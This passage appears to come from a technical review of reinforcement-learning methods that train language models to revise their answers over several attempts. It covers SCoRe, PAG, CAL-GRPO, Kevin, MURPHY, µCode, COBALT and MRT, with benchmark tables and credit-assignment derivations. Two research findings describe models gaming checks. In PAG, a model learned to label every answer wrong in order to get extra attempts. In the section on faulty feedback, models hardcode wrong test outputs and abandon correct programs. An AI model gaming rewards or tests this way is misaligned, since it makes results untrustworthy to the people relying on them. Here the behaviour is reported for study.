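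In programming, by contrast, the gain came entirely from the second attempt. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe on one set of problems and tested it on HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. The base model scored 53.7% on its first attempt and 56.7% on its second. The SCoRe-trained model scored 52.4% on its first attempt, a drop of two problems, and 64.6% on its second. The share of problems where the second attempt corrected a wrong answer nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

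Two attempts take more computation than one, and Huang and colleagues had insisted on comparing methods that use equal amounts. Kumar and colleagues did so by allowing each method 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy on MATH by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each of them once raised it by 10.5 points.

The model was trained to make two attempts. When the researchers let it make ten, its accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then leveled off.

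They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

- Without Stage I, the model scored 59.2% and then 61.4% on MATH.
- Without the bonus, it scored 60.0% and then 62.6%.
- With training on single attempts only, it scored 61.8% and then 59.4%.
- With STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II, it scored 56.2% and then 58.4%.

Training on single attempts produced the best first answers, but revision made them worse. SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher than the accuracy of those first answers, a smaller advantage than the comparison with the base model suggests. Removing either Stage I or the bonus cut the gain between attempts roughly in half. It is uncertain which parts matter most, because the paper gives a single figure for each version and the bonus changed final accuracy by the equivalent of nine problems.

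### Replications on open models

For *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reimplemented SCoRe because the original code was not public. They compared it with plain two-attempt training and with their own method, PAG. Each entry in the table gives first-attempt accuracy followed by final accuracy. The first two columns of results are for MATH problems, and the last is an average over four mathematics benchmarks.

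| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.6, 62.4 | 32.4, 32.4 | 34.7, 35.5 |
| Two attempts, plain | 62.1, 64.0 | 33.3, 35.4 | 35.8, 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9, 63.9 | 32.0, 35.2 | 34.8, 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2, 65.2 | 35.1, 36.7 | 36.3, 38.3 |

The replication confirmed the collapse. On the smallest model, plain training quickly reduced how often the second answer differed from the first, and SCoRe reduced it less. But this made little difference to accuracy. SCoRe matched plain training on the two models tested on MATH and scored half a point higher on the third. A model that repeats most of its first answers can evidently gain about as much from a second attempt as one that revises more often.

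PAG has the model judge its first answer and write a second only if it judges the first to be wrong. During training, the model earns rewards for correct judgments as well as correct answers. When the model had to revise regardless of its judgment, it soon stopped changing its answers.

Like SCoRe, PAG credits each step only with its own reward. When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues passed later rewards back to earlier steps, the model began to label every answer incorrect. This lost it almost no reward, because mislabeling a correct answer forfeited the 1 point for an accurate judgment but opened a second attempt, where repeating the correct answer earned the point back. The longer horizon did harm here because the objective summed rewards over all attempts, so an extra attempt gave the model another chance to earn reward.

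The researchers also asked the models to judge answers directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SCoRe identified 0.4% of its wrong answers, compared with 65.8% for the one trained with PAG. The SCoRe model also recognized only 14.3% of its correct answers, so it may have failed partly because it could not give a usable verdict. The 7-billion-parameter model identified 15.2% of wrong answers after SCoRe training, hardly more than the 14.3% it identified before that training. Training on revisions alone did not reliably teach these models to recognize their mistakes.

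### Limits that later work has found

Other results suggest that the model must already have some ability for training to build on. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* found that the Stage I penalty made training break down on small models. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models with weak reasoning in Korean and then gave them mathematics problems with wrong solutions to correct. The training did not produce self-correction in Korean.

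Long reasoning traces make self-correction harder in practice because the second attempt has to share the context window with the whole of the first. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) doubled SCoRe's token budget for this reason in tests on Qwen3 models, but many rewrites still ran out of room on the easier benchmarks. SCoRe had about the same pass rate as Reflexion, a prompting method in which the model writes a short note on its first attempt and starts again, but SCoRe's average accuracy was lower.

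Reasoning models can also revise before they finish answering, without a second prompt. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight such models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. This resembles behavior collapse, although the cause may be different.

Models can notice some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that the models could recover, even without special training in reasoning. But planted mistakes may be easier to notice than those a model makes itself. Similarly, the model trained with Pair-SFT got better at correcting the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own.

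One response is to train on smaller units. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from a partial solution that ends in a wrong step and trains the model to prefer a continuation that corrects the step over one that leaves it uncorrected. The comparison covers only what comes directly after the mistake, an even shorter horizon than SCoRe's.

SCoRe remains a standard baseline, but papers don't always use the name for the same setting. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* keeps the original bonus of 10 and passes no credit between attempts. In the *DRIFT* (2026) version, the model is told when its first answer is wrong, so the results belong with those of methods that use feedback.

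### MM-ReCoder: several revisions of the same first answer

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the two-stage idea to GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a program that reproduces a chart from an image. Unlike in SCoRe, the model receives some feedback between attempts, either the chart its program drew or an error message, but no score. Plain two-attempt training again led to copying.

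In MM-ReCoder's first stage, the model writes one first attempt and then eight revisions of it, whereas GRPO would normally compare eight independent pairs of attempts. With independent pairs, if one pair starts with a chart that earns a reward of 0.9, another starts with one that earns 0.6, and the model copies both unchanged, the first pair gets the higher advantage even though its second attempt improved nothing. When the revisions share a first attempt, differences in reward come only from the revisions, and the update applies only to them.

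The second stage returns to independent pairs of attempts. It rewards only the final chart and applies that reward to the tokens of both attempts, so here the first attempt is credited with a reward that comes after it ends, as in E-RL². The first charts still scored about as well as under most other training schemes, which gives no sign that the model was using them as probes.

The table compares several versions on a chart benchmark, with scores out of 100. "Improved" is the share of charts that the second attempt made better, and "copied" is the share of second attempts that repeated the first program. In the versions marked "both attempts", the first score counted at half weight and any improvement earned a small fixed bonus.

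| Rollouts | Reward | First score | Second score | Improved | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Final only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Independent | Both attempts | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | Revisions only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared, then independent | Final only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| Shared, then independent | Both attempts | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 81.1% |
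| Independent, then shared | Final only | 83.6 | 85.0 | 2.9% | 46.7% |

Sharing the first attempt reduced copying, and adding the second stage raised the scores while keeping most of that benefit. When the researchers added both a first-attempt reward and the bonus to the second stage, copying rose again, to 81.1%, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Reversing the order of the stages also failed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer producing enough different revisions to learn from after training on independent pairs.

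They attribute the copying to the base model's poor revisions. When a first program already runs, changing it lowers the score on average, so training favors leaving it alone. The base model's figures imply the same incentive for SCoRe. An extra round of supervised training on successful revisions did not stop the copying. The two reinforcement learning stages taught the model to revise even without prior supervised training.

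The best combination beat the strongest version without a shared first attempt by only half a point, 86.0 against 85.5. The finished model, which also used another model's judgment of the charts as a reward, scored 83.5 on the first attempt and 84.8 on the second. A counterpart trained on single attempts scored 84.3 with one attempt. For charts that had already rendered, the second attempt added 0.3 points on average. Most of the improvement came from programs that had crashed, where the model had an error message to work from.

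## Retrying after feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, the model must judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu gave the model that information. For each training question, they draw a number of attempts from 1 to 5 and tell the model how many remain. A checker grades each answer. If the answer is wrong, the model is told so and tries again with its earlier attempts still in context. The trial ends at the first correct answer or when the attempts run out.

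The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, to make multiple attempts at 8,000 questions, and trained another copy on single attempts for comparison. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the multi-attempt model scored 45.6% with one attempt and 52.5% with two. The single-attempt model improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%, so feedback that its first answer was wrong helped it very little. These averages do not show how much of the multi-attempt model's gain would have come from a second attempt made without access to the first attempt or the feedback.

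The 3.3-point lead on the first attempt is less convincing. It comes from three of the five benchmarks, since the single-attempt model did better on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. One of the three, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. Chung and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### What a failed attempt costs

In this scheme, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the required format earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1. The paper is ambiguous about how these rewards combine. According to its text, a trial earns 1 if any attempt is correct, with no penalty for earlier failures. But its formula for the objective adds up the rewards of all the attempts, so a wrong answer in the required format followed by a correct one would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

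Under either penalty rule, a probing first attempt can earn a higher average reward than a direct one. In the earlier comparison, the direct attempt and its retry each pass with probability 0.5, while the probe passes with probability 0.3 and its retry with probability 0.9. If a later success cancels the penalty, the average reward is 0.625 for the direct attempt and 0.895 for the probe. If every failure subtracts 0.5 from the reward, the averages are 0.375 and 0.545, so the probe's advantage shrinks but remains.

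The training algorithm puts a different obstacle in the way. Chung and colleagues used PPO, in which a second network, the value network, predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of later surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each δ is any reward received at that token plus the change in the value network's prediction. The researchers set the discount factor to 1, which suggests a horizon as long as the trial, but they set λ to 0.99. If λ applies to each token, as is usual with language models, a δ 500 tokens later gets less than 1% of its full weight, so the first attempt gets little direct credit for a successful retry. A failed attempt that helps the retry gets credit mainly if the value network already predicts from that attempt that the retry will go better.

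### How much each attempt should count

The feedback in the mathematics and maze experiments of Ildiz and colleagues is just as sparse. It tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks it to solve the problem again from scratch. Their goal is a success in any of K attempts, and the weights in CAL-GRPO follow from that goal in a few lines. Let $p_i$ be the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds if the trial gets that far. If these chances do not depend on what the model wrote earlier, then

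$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_K)$$

The effect of a small improvement in attempt $i$ is the derivative of this expression:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j<i}(1-p_j)\;\times\;\prod_{j>i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that all earlier attempts fail and the trial reaches attempt $i$. This factor arises automatically in training because trials stop at the first success, so later attempts appear in fewer rollouts. The second product is the chance that all later attempts fail. Ordinary training does not include this factor, so CAL-GRPO adds it as a multiplier.

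Suppose the three attempts in a trial succeed with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The last two columns of the table show how much a small improvement in each attempt counts in the average update.

| Attempt | Chance of reaching it | CAL-GRPO multiplier | Counts for, CAL-GRPO | Counts for, plain per-attempt credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
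| Third | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Improving the third attempt would raise the objective the most, but plain per-attempt credit gives the first attempt more than three times as much weight as the third. Ildiz and colleagues describe this as optimizing a discounted objective, in which later attempts count less because the model reaches them less often.

Unlike the constant cross-attempt discount γ, this discount reduces the weight of the later attempt itself and varies with first-attempt accuracy. When that accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the weight of the second attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the model gets less and less training in correction. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants few attempts. Ildiz and colleagues recommend plain per-attempt credit for that purpose, and it led to the fewest attempts per problem in their MATH experiment.

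The derivation holds only if later attempts don't depend on the content of earlier ones. Otherwise an early attempt can also change the later success rates, which adds a term to the derivative that neither rule includes. The proof by Ildiz and colleagues also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The experiments included it, and in a comparison on mazes, training was faster with it under all three credit rules.

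The model could read its earlier attempts in the experiments, so the experiments test the weights outside the conditions of the proof. CAL-GRPO solved the most problems in the two-attempt MATH runs, and the methods ranked in the same order on mazes with a limit of four attempts. The weights changed as the derivation predicts. On the smallest mazes, retries became very reliable and the first attempt's weight fell sharply. On the largest mazes, retries kept failing and the weights stayed closer together. Responses grew shorter during training, so the gains did not come from longer answers.

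CAL-GRPO needs enough failures to estimate how well retries work, but fewer rollouts reach a second attempt as first attempts improve. Increasing the group size from 10 to 16 rollouts helped all three methods on mazes, and helped CAL-GRPO most clearly early in training.

The shortest-path puzzle with a trap violates the assumption most directly, yet CAL-GRPO did best there too. The proof does not explain this result. A plausible reason is that the model had to learn to interpret its own failed attempt, and CAL-GRPO's weights kept more of the update on the attempt where the model practiced this.

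### Reinforcing only the reflection

Between attempts, a model can also write text that no checker grades. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) has the model comment on what went wrong after a failure, then try again with the comment in its context. If the retry succeeds, GRPO reinforces the comment's tokens. All other tokens have zero advantage, so GRPO doesn't directly train either attempt.

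This method is nearly the reverse of SCoRe, which credits each attempt only with its own reward. It trains the model only on the reflection, which is useful only for a later attempt. It also avoids the dilemma of the probing attempt, because the model reflects after it has already failed, which uses extra tokens but gives up no reward.

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model must call the right software tool with the right settings. In the second, Countdown, it must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers first collected the problems each model had failed, then trained it only on those. The table averages the published accuracies over the trained models. The retry columns count a problem as solved if either attempt succeeded.

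| Task | First attempt, before | After retry, before | First attempt, trained | After retry, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (4 models) | 52.9% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Countdown (6 models) | 14.6% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 35.5% |

Reflection became more useful after training, with the gain from a retry rising from 3.5 to 4.7 points on function calls and from 4.8 to 8.6 on Countdown. First attempts improved more, by 7.8 and 12.3 points respectively, although the training never rewarded them. The largest improvement was on Countdown, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 6.0% to 34.9%.

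Bensal and colleagues suspect that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. But the reward does not prevent a reflection from containing the solution, which the retry could then copy. In that case, training would reinforce ordinary problem-solving, which would also explain the better first attempts. The researchers observed that trained reflections were shorter, clearer and more general, which is some evidence against this explanation. The main comparison also lacks a retry without a reflection, so it cannot separate the benefit of the reflection from that of a second try.

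A reflection can also help with problems other than the one it was written about. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a batch of another model's attempts and writes new standing instructions for it. The first model is prompted to write instructions that will help on future tasks, but its reward is the average score when the old batch is replayed under the new instructions. Using the same tasks before and after makes the comparison fair, but it also rewards instructions that fit only those tasks.

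### Kevin: crediting a slow program for a faster one

Programming tasks can give a model more feedback than whether its answer is correct. A program that fails produces an error message or a failed test, and one that works can still be too slow. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a standard PyTorch version divided by the kernel's own.

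For each task, the model runs 16 parallel trials of four attempts. After each attempt, it sees the test results and timing. Its full reasoning would soon overflow the context window, so the software keeps only the kernels, the feedback and the model's short summary of its reasoning. A trial continues after a correct kernel because a later one may be faster.

Baronio and colleagues first tried two simple credit rules. Crediting each kernel with its own score gave nothing to an early kernel that led to a fast one. Giving every kernel the best score of the trial ignored what each had contributed. They then tried two rules in between, each with a discount of 0.4 and of 0.8:

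$$\text{sum: } C_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } C_t = \max_{i \ge t}\; \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Suppose the model writes a kernel that fails, then a correct but slow one that scores 0.8, then a fast one that scores 1.8. These scores lead to quite different credits.

| Rule | Failed kernel | Slow kernel | Fast kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
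| Best score for all | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sum, discount 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.8 |
| Sum, discount 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| Maximum, discount 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Maximum, discount 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.8 |

When rewards are summed with a discount of 0.8, the slow kernel gets more credit than the fast one only because another attempt follows it. Kevin's training compares all 64 kernels for a task with one average, so such differences add noise to the update but do not bias it.

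The model trained on the sum with a discount of 0.4 improved most over eight attempts, although its first attempts were weaker. Training on the maximum with a discount of 0.8 worked better when the model had fewer attempts. At 0.4, a score one attempt ahead counts for 40% and a score three attempts ahead for about 6%, so the rule that worked best over a long series gave little weight to scores beyond the next attempt. The researchers lacked the computing power to test more settings, including other numbers of training attempts.

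They also compared Kevin with the same base model trained on single attempts. Each model wrote 128 kernels for each of 100 new tasks. The table shows the average speedup across tasks, using the fastest correct kernel for each task and counting a task with no correct kernel as 0.

| Training | 128 trials of 1 attempt | 32 trials of 4 | 16 trials of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several attempts (Kevin) | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
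| Single attempts | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Without revision, the single-attempt model did slightly better than Kevin, but Kevin gained three times as much from revision. With eight attempts per trial, both models solved 82% of the tasks and beat PyTorch on 43%. Kevin's code ran at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on 20% of the tasks, compared with 16% for the single-attempt model. Because the two models differ in every part of their training that involves revision, the table does not isolate the effect of crediting early attempts.

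### MURPHY: passing the best revision back

Kevin's training samples only one continuation of each kernel, so an early attempt's credit depends on how that continuation happened to go. *MURPHY* (2025) describes a method that samples several. The model first writes eight programs for a problem. For each program that fails some tests, it then writes a new group of eight revisions, using the program and its error messages or failed tests as input. A two-attempt tree can therefore hold up to 72 programs.

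Scores then travel from the revisions back to the programs they came from. The researchers tried two rules. The first gives a failed program the better of its own score and its best revision's score:

$$\tilde{r}(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{C}(v)} \tilde{r}(u)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(v)$ is the set of revisions of program $v$. The second averages the program's own score with γ times the mean score of its revisions. GRPO then compares each program with the others in its group of eight.

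Under the any-success objective, a failed program should get credit equal to the chance that a single retry succeeds. With pass-or-fail scores, neither rule does this. The expected maximum is the chance that at least one of eight retries succeeds, which is 57% if each revision passes with probability 0.1 and 99.6% if each passes with probability 0.5. A failure that the model can repair half the time therefore earns almost as much as a correct program. The average with γ = 1 gives too little credit because it halves the credit for later success, like a cross-attempt discount of 0.5. In the example with two openings, the average would narrowly favor the direct one, 0.625 to 0.615, while the maximum would score both at nearly 1. MURPHY actually scores programs by the share of tests they pass, which leaves more differences to learn from.

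Training with the maximum worked better than training with the average for OLMo-2-7B, but made little difference for Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers trained both models with each rule and tested them on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. After three attempts, OLMo-2-7B scored 52.2% on HumanEval with the maximum and 41.9% with the average. Much of that gap was already there on the first attempt, before any revision, when the scores were 45.5% and 37.4%. On MBPP, the gap was only 1.5 points on the first attempt and grew to 5.3 by the third. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was about one point on each benchmark, no larger than the usual variation between test runs.

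MURPHY's main baseline explored revisions in the same way but gave every attempt in a sequence the final score. With three attempts, MURPHY outperformed all the baselines on both benchmarks for all three models tested, beating the strongest baseline by up to 6.2 points. With one attempt, it was roughly level, though 1.3 points behind in one case. These results are consistent with MURPHY mainly teaching revision. They do not show that the model learned to make its failed attempts more informative, because better revisions would produce the same gains.

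The tree takes a lot of compute. Discarding the groups of revisions whose scores varied least cut the time per training step by 21% and lowered accuracy after three attempts by less than a point. The model still had to write all 72 programs, because the software can't compare their scores until they are written.

### Whether the next attempt is horizon enough

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue that code generation is *one-step recoverable*, meaning that a model can write the correct program at any point, whatever it wrote before. Training can therefore reward each attempt only for its own result. They call their method µCode.

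Their formal definition uses the advantage of the best possible policy. This is the value of taking an action and acting perfectly afterwards, minus the value of acting perfectly from the start:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 1$$

As written, the condition excludes nothing, because no action can beat perfect play and $A^*$ is never above 0. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates it as $-1 \le A^* \le 0$, so that one bad attempt reduces the expected return by at most 1. But in Jain and colleagues' setup, a trial ends at the first success and earns at most 1 in total, so this bound holds for every task of this kind, including one where the best first attempt is a probe.

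The argument therefore rests on its informal part, which is that a program's correctness depends on the problem and not on earlier attempts, so the perfect policy can ignore them. This reasoning fails for the two-armed bandit from the background section. The bandit is one-step recoverable, because a player who knows which arm is better can pull it at any time, regardless of earlier pulls, and one bad pull lowers the total reward by at most 1. But an agent that maximizes the expected reward of each pull never tries arm B and earns 6 over ten pulls, while an agent that tries B first earns 7.7.

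A perfect policy does not need to explore because it already produces the correct answer. When a language model fails a programming problem, either the problem statement is ambiguous or the model cannot find the solution in one try. What it can do next may depend heavily on what its last attempt revealed.

Jain and colleagues also prove that their method's shortfall from an expert grows at most linearly with the number of attempts, rather than quadratically. The bound includes a term for how well the model can imitate the expert at best. When the model cannot write the correct program from the problem alone, that term is large and the bound guarantees little. The bound limits how far errors can compound but does not show whether a longer horizon would do better.

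The method trains a second network, the verifier, to score programs. For each problem, the software picks the highest-scoring program the model has written. The model then learns to write that program after every recorded history, whatever errors it contains.

The results are mixed. The table shows accuracy with up to three attempts and one program per attempt. Multi-STaR trains the model to imitate its own successful trials.

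| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| µCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

µCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four columns but fell below the untrained model in two. When the verifier also chose among five programs at each attempt, µCode was clearly ahead at the smaller size and about level at the larger. The training set had only 374 problems. Multi-STaR does credit early attempts for a later success, because it imitates whole trials that end in a correct program. But µCode also differs from it in letting a verifier choose what to imitate, so its lead over Multi-STaR cannot show that such credit is unnecessary.

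In *COBALT*, Chen and colleagues let a reference model make up to three attempts at each problem and save the sequence of attempts. They cut each sequence after every attempt and train a model to write only the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that program passes, so an attempt gets no credit for anything that follows it. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, this training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 9.0 points to 31.7% and that of Qwen3-8B by 6.2 points to 38.5%. It matched or beat two reinforcement learning methods that trained on whole sequences. Models trained on at most three attempts kept improving when they were allowed up to eight.

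This is good evidence that single-step rewards can teach a model to use feedback with less computation. It is weaker evidence on whether early attempts could be made more useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real models fall short of the perfect policy, and they handle this by discarding every trial without a correct program. This removes many of the problems where exploring would help a model most.

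They also prove that the single-step objective stays close to the multi-attempt one if the trained model stays close to the reference model, though the gap grows with the number of attempts. In the multi-attempt objective, the current model writes the earlier attempts, so changing how it opens a trial can increase its reward later. In the single-step objective, the reference model has already written them. Keeping the trained model close to the reference model also prevents it from learning a very different way of opening a trial, however much reward that would earn.

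Other results favor a longer horizon. Baronio and colleagues abandoned own-score credit when training a model to write kernels, where a slow version is often a step towards a fast one. *MURPHY* reports higher accuracy than µCode after three attempts on every model and benchmark in its comparison. But µCode imitates programs that a verifier selects, whereas MURPHY uses GRPO, so the methods differ in more than their horizon. A clean test would train the same model on the same trials and change only whether early attempts receive credit for later ones. Ildiz and colleagues came closest to this test and found that whole-rollout credit did worse than own-score credit on MATH but better on the shortest-path puzzle.

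### When the feedback is wrong

All these schemes train the model to act on feedback, which assumes the feedback is right. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when it is wrong by adding incorrect tests to programming problems. In one case, the model's first program passed every correct test, including the hidden ones, but failed two tests whose expected outputs were wrong. After seeing one of those two tests, the model changed the program to pass it, and the new program failed most of the hidden tests.

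Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs in this way, sometimes by hardcoding the wrong expected output. Chen and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking* because the model exploits faulty feedback during a trial, while its weights are fixed. Adding trials with incorrect tests to the training data made their models more resistant but did not eliminate the problem. A single wrong test can therefore make a retry worse than the attempt it replaces. Stopping at the first success does not prevent this, because a correct program fails the faulty test and the trial continues.

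## Progress rewards inside one reasoning trace

In the schemes so far, a prompt or a checker's verdict separates one attempt from the next. Reasoning models often try several approaches within a single response, before they give a gradable answer. They write a long trace between special markers, where words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" often signal a change of direction. Ordinary training gives the whole trace one outcome reward. Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), from Qu and colleagues, also rewards the model for getting closer to the answer along the way.

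MRT treats the trace as a trial and each block of reasoning as an episode. A block usually contains no final answer, so the software makes the model produce one. It cuts the trace after the block and adds a line saying that time is up, and the model gives its best answer. Repeating this several times gives an estimate of how accurate the model would be if it stopped there. The *progress reward* for block $j$ is the change in that accuracy:

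$$q_j = p_j - p_{j-1}$$

Here $p_j$ is the accuracy after $j$ blocks, and $p_0$ is the accuracy with no reasoning. A block that raises accuracy from 30% to 50% earns a reward of 0.2, and one that lowers accuracy earns a negative reward.

### Long traces that stopped gaining accuracy

Before training anything, Qu and colleagues used forced answers to examine DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took 40 competition problems from Omni-MATH and sampled four responses to each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. After every fifth block, they forced eight answers.

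Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on in responses of 6 to 10 blocks, but in responses of 41 to 45 blocks it did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping these longer responses early and taking a majority vote over several forced answers often worked better than letting the model continue. In those cases, the partial trace already held enough information for a better answer, but further reasoning did not produce one.

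Qu and colleagues attribute the problem to training with outcome rewards, which reinforces every block of a successful trace, whether or not the block was useful. The study cannot establish that cause. Hard problems tend to produce long responses, and a model tends to stop once it has found a convincing answer, so the earlier reasoning in a trace of more than 40 blocks probably failed. The model had also learned by imitation, although the model it imitated was trained with reinforcement learning. Finally, the study divided 160 responses by length, which left few in each group.

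The researchers also compared the long traces with a model that answers directly, without extended reasoning. That comparison favors the direct model because it counts a problem as solved if any of up to 32 answers is correct, even though picking out the correct one would require a checker.

### Cumulative regret, and what can be minimized

Qu and colleagues derive the progress reward from *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall from the best comparable policy:

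$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(p_j^* - p_j\right)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of blocks, and $p_j^*$ is the accuracy that the best possible fine-tuned version of the model could reach with $j$ blocks. On a plot of accuracy against the amount of reasoning, regret is the area between that best version's curve and the model's own. Regret includes the gap at every stopping point, so a model with low regret should do well whether its users allow it a few blocks or many.

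Training can minimize regret even though $p_j^*$ is unknown. The best policy's accuracies do not depend on the weights being trained, so they drop out of the gradient. Minimizing regret is therefore the same as maximizing $p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k$, which can be estimated from forced answers. Qu and colleagues conclude that training cannot minimize regret directly because $p_j^*$ is unknown, but the missing value only prevents anyone from measuring the true regret. In their experiments, they report regret relative to an imaginary policy that is always right, so the figure is one minus the model's average accuracy over the token budget.

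Progress is a substitute for this sum, and it weights the blocks differently. Each $p_j$ equals $p_0$ plus all the progress up to that point, so

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k = k\,p_0 + k\,q_1 + (k-1)\,q_2 + \dots + q_k$$

An early gain improves the result at every later stopping point, so minimizing regret gives the first block's progress $k$ times the weight of the last block's. MRT's objective weights them equally.

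Cumulative regret also links MRT to RL². Duan and colleagues had already noted that maximizing the total reward of a trial is equivalent to minimizing a standard form of cumulative regret. Qu and colleagues argue that minimizing regret gives the best balance of exploration and exploitation. RL² minimizes regret over episodes, which is a further reason to doubt their description of it as "only exploitation". Hoppmann and Scholz take the usual view that rewarding all the episodes creates an implicit need to explore early.

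The label "only exploitation" has more support as a description of what can go wrong in training. In Ray Maze, another of Norman and Clune's environments where exploring reduces early reward, RL² earned an average of 0, compared with 0.47 for their method with a separate exploring policy. But in that case RL² failed to find the best policy under its objective. As a description of an objective, the label fits SCoRe's per-attempt credit better, and Qu and colleagues place SCoRe at the exploitative end of their spectrum.

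### How far ahead the progress reward looks

Summed over a trace, the progress rewards telescope, because every accuracy in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_k - p_{k-1}) = p_k - p_0$$

Only the final and initial accuracies remain, and the initial accuracy does not depend on what the model writes in its trace. If training credited each block with its own progress and the progress of all later blocks, the bonus would on average push the model in the same direction as the outcome reward.

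The bonus changes the objective only when training credits it block by block, as MRT's formal objective does. In that objective, an earlier version of the model writes the reasoning before each block, and the current model receives a bonus only for the progress made in that block.

Suppose a model's forced answers are correct 20% of the time before any reasoning, 10% after the first block and 70% after the second. In the first block, the model might test a special case that rules out its initial guess, and have no good answer until it uses the result in the second block. Total progress is 0.5, with −0.1 from the first block and 0.6 from the second. With a direct opening instead of this exploratory one, accuracy might rise from 20% to 40% after the first block and 50% after the second. The table shows the average credit for the first block under several rules, where α is the weight of the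 progress bonus.

| Credit for the first block | Exploratory | Direct | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own progress | −0.1 | 0.2 | Direct |
| All progress from there on | 0.5 | 0.3 | Exploratory |
| Outcome | 0.7 | 0.5 | Exploratory |
| Outcome plus own progress, α = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | Exploratory |
| Outcome plus own progress, α = 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Direct |
| Sum of accuracies, two blocks | 0.8 | 0.9 | Direct |
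| Sum of accuracies, third block changes nothing | 1.5 | 1.4 | Exploratory |

MRT keeps the outcome reward, which extends to the end of the trace and can make up for the short horizon of the bonus. The exploratory block's credit is 0.7 − 0.1α and the direct block's is 0.5 + 0.2α, so the exploratory block gets more credit when α is below two thirds. More generally, giving up $d$ in immediate accuracy to gain $g$ in final accuracy increases a block's credit when $g$ is greater than α$d$. A small α therefore discourages only exploration with a small return. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MRT, sets α to 0.3. However, these credits are averages. In a single rollout, every block shares the same outcome of 0 or 1, while the progress reward is specific to one block, so the bonus may influence early training more than its weight suggests.

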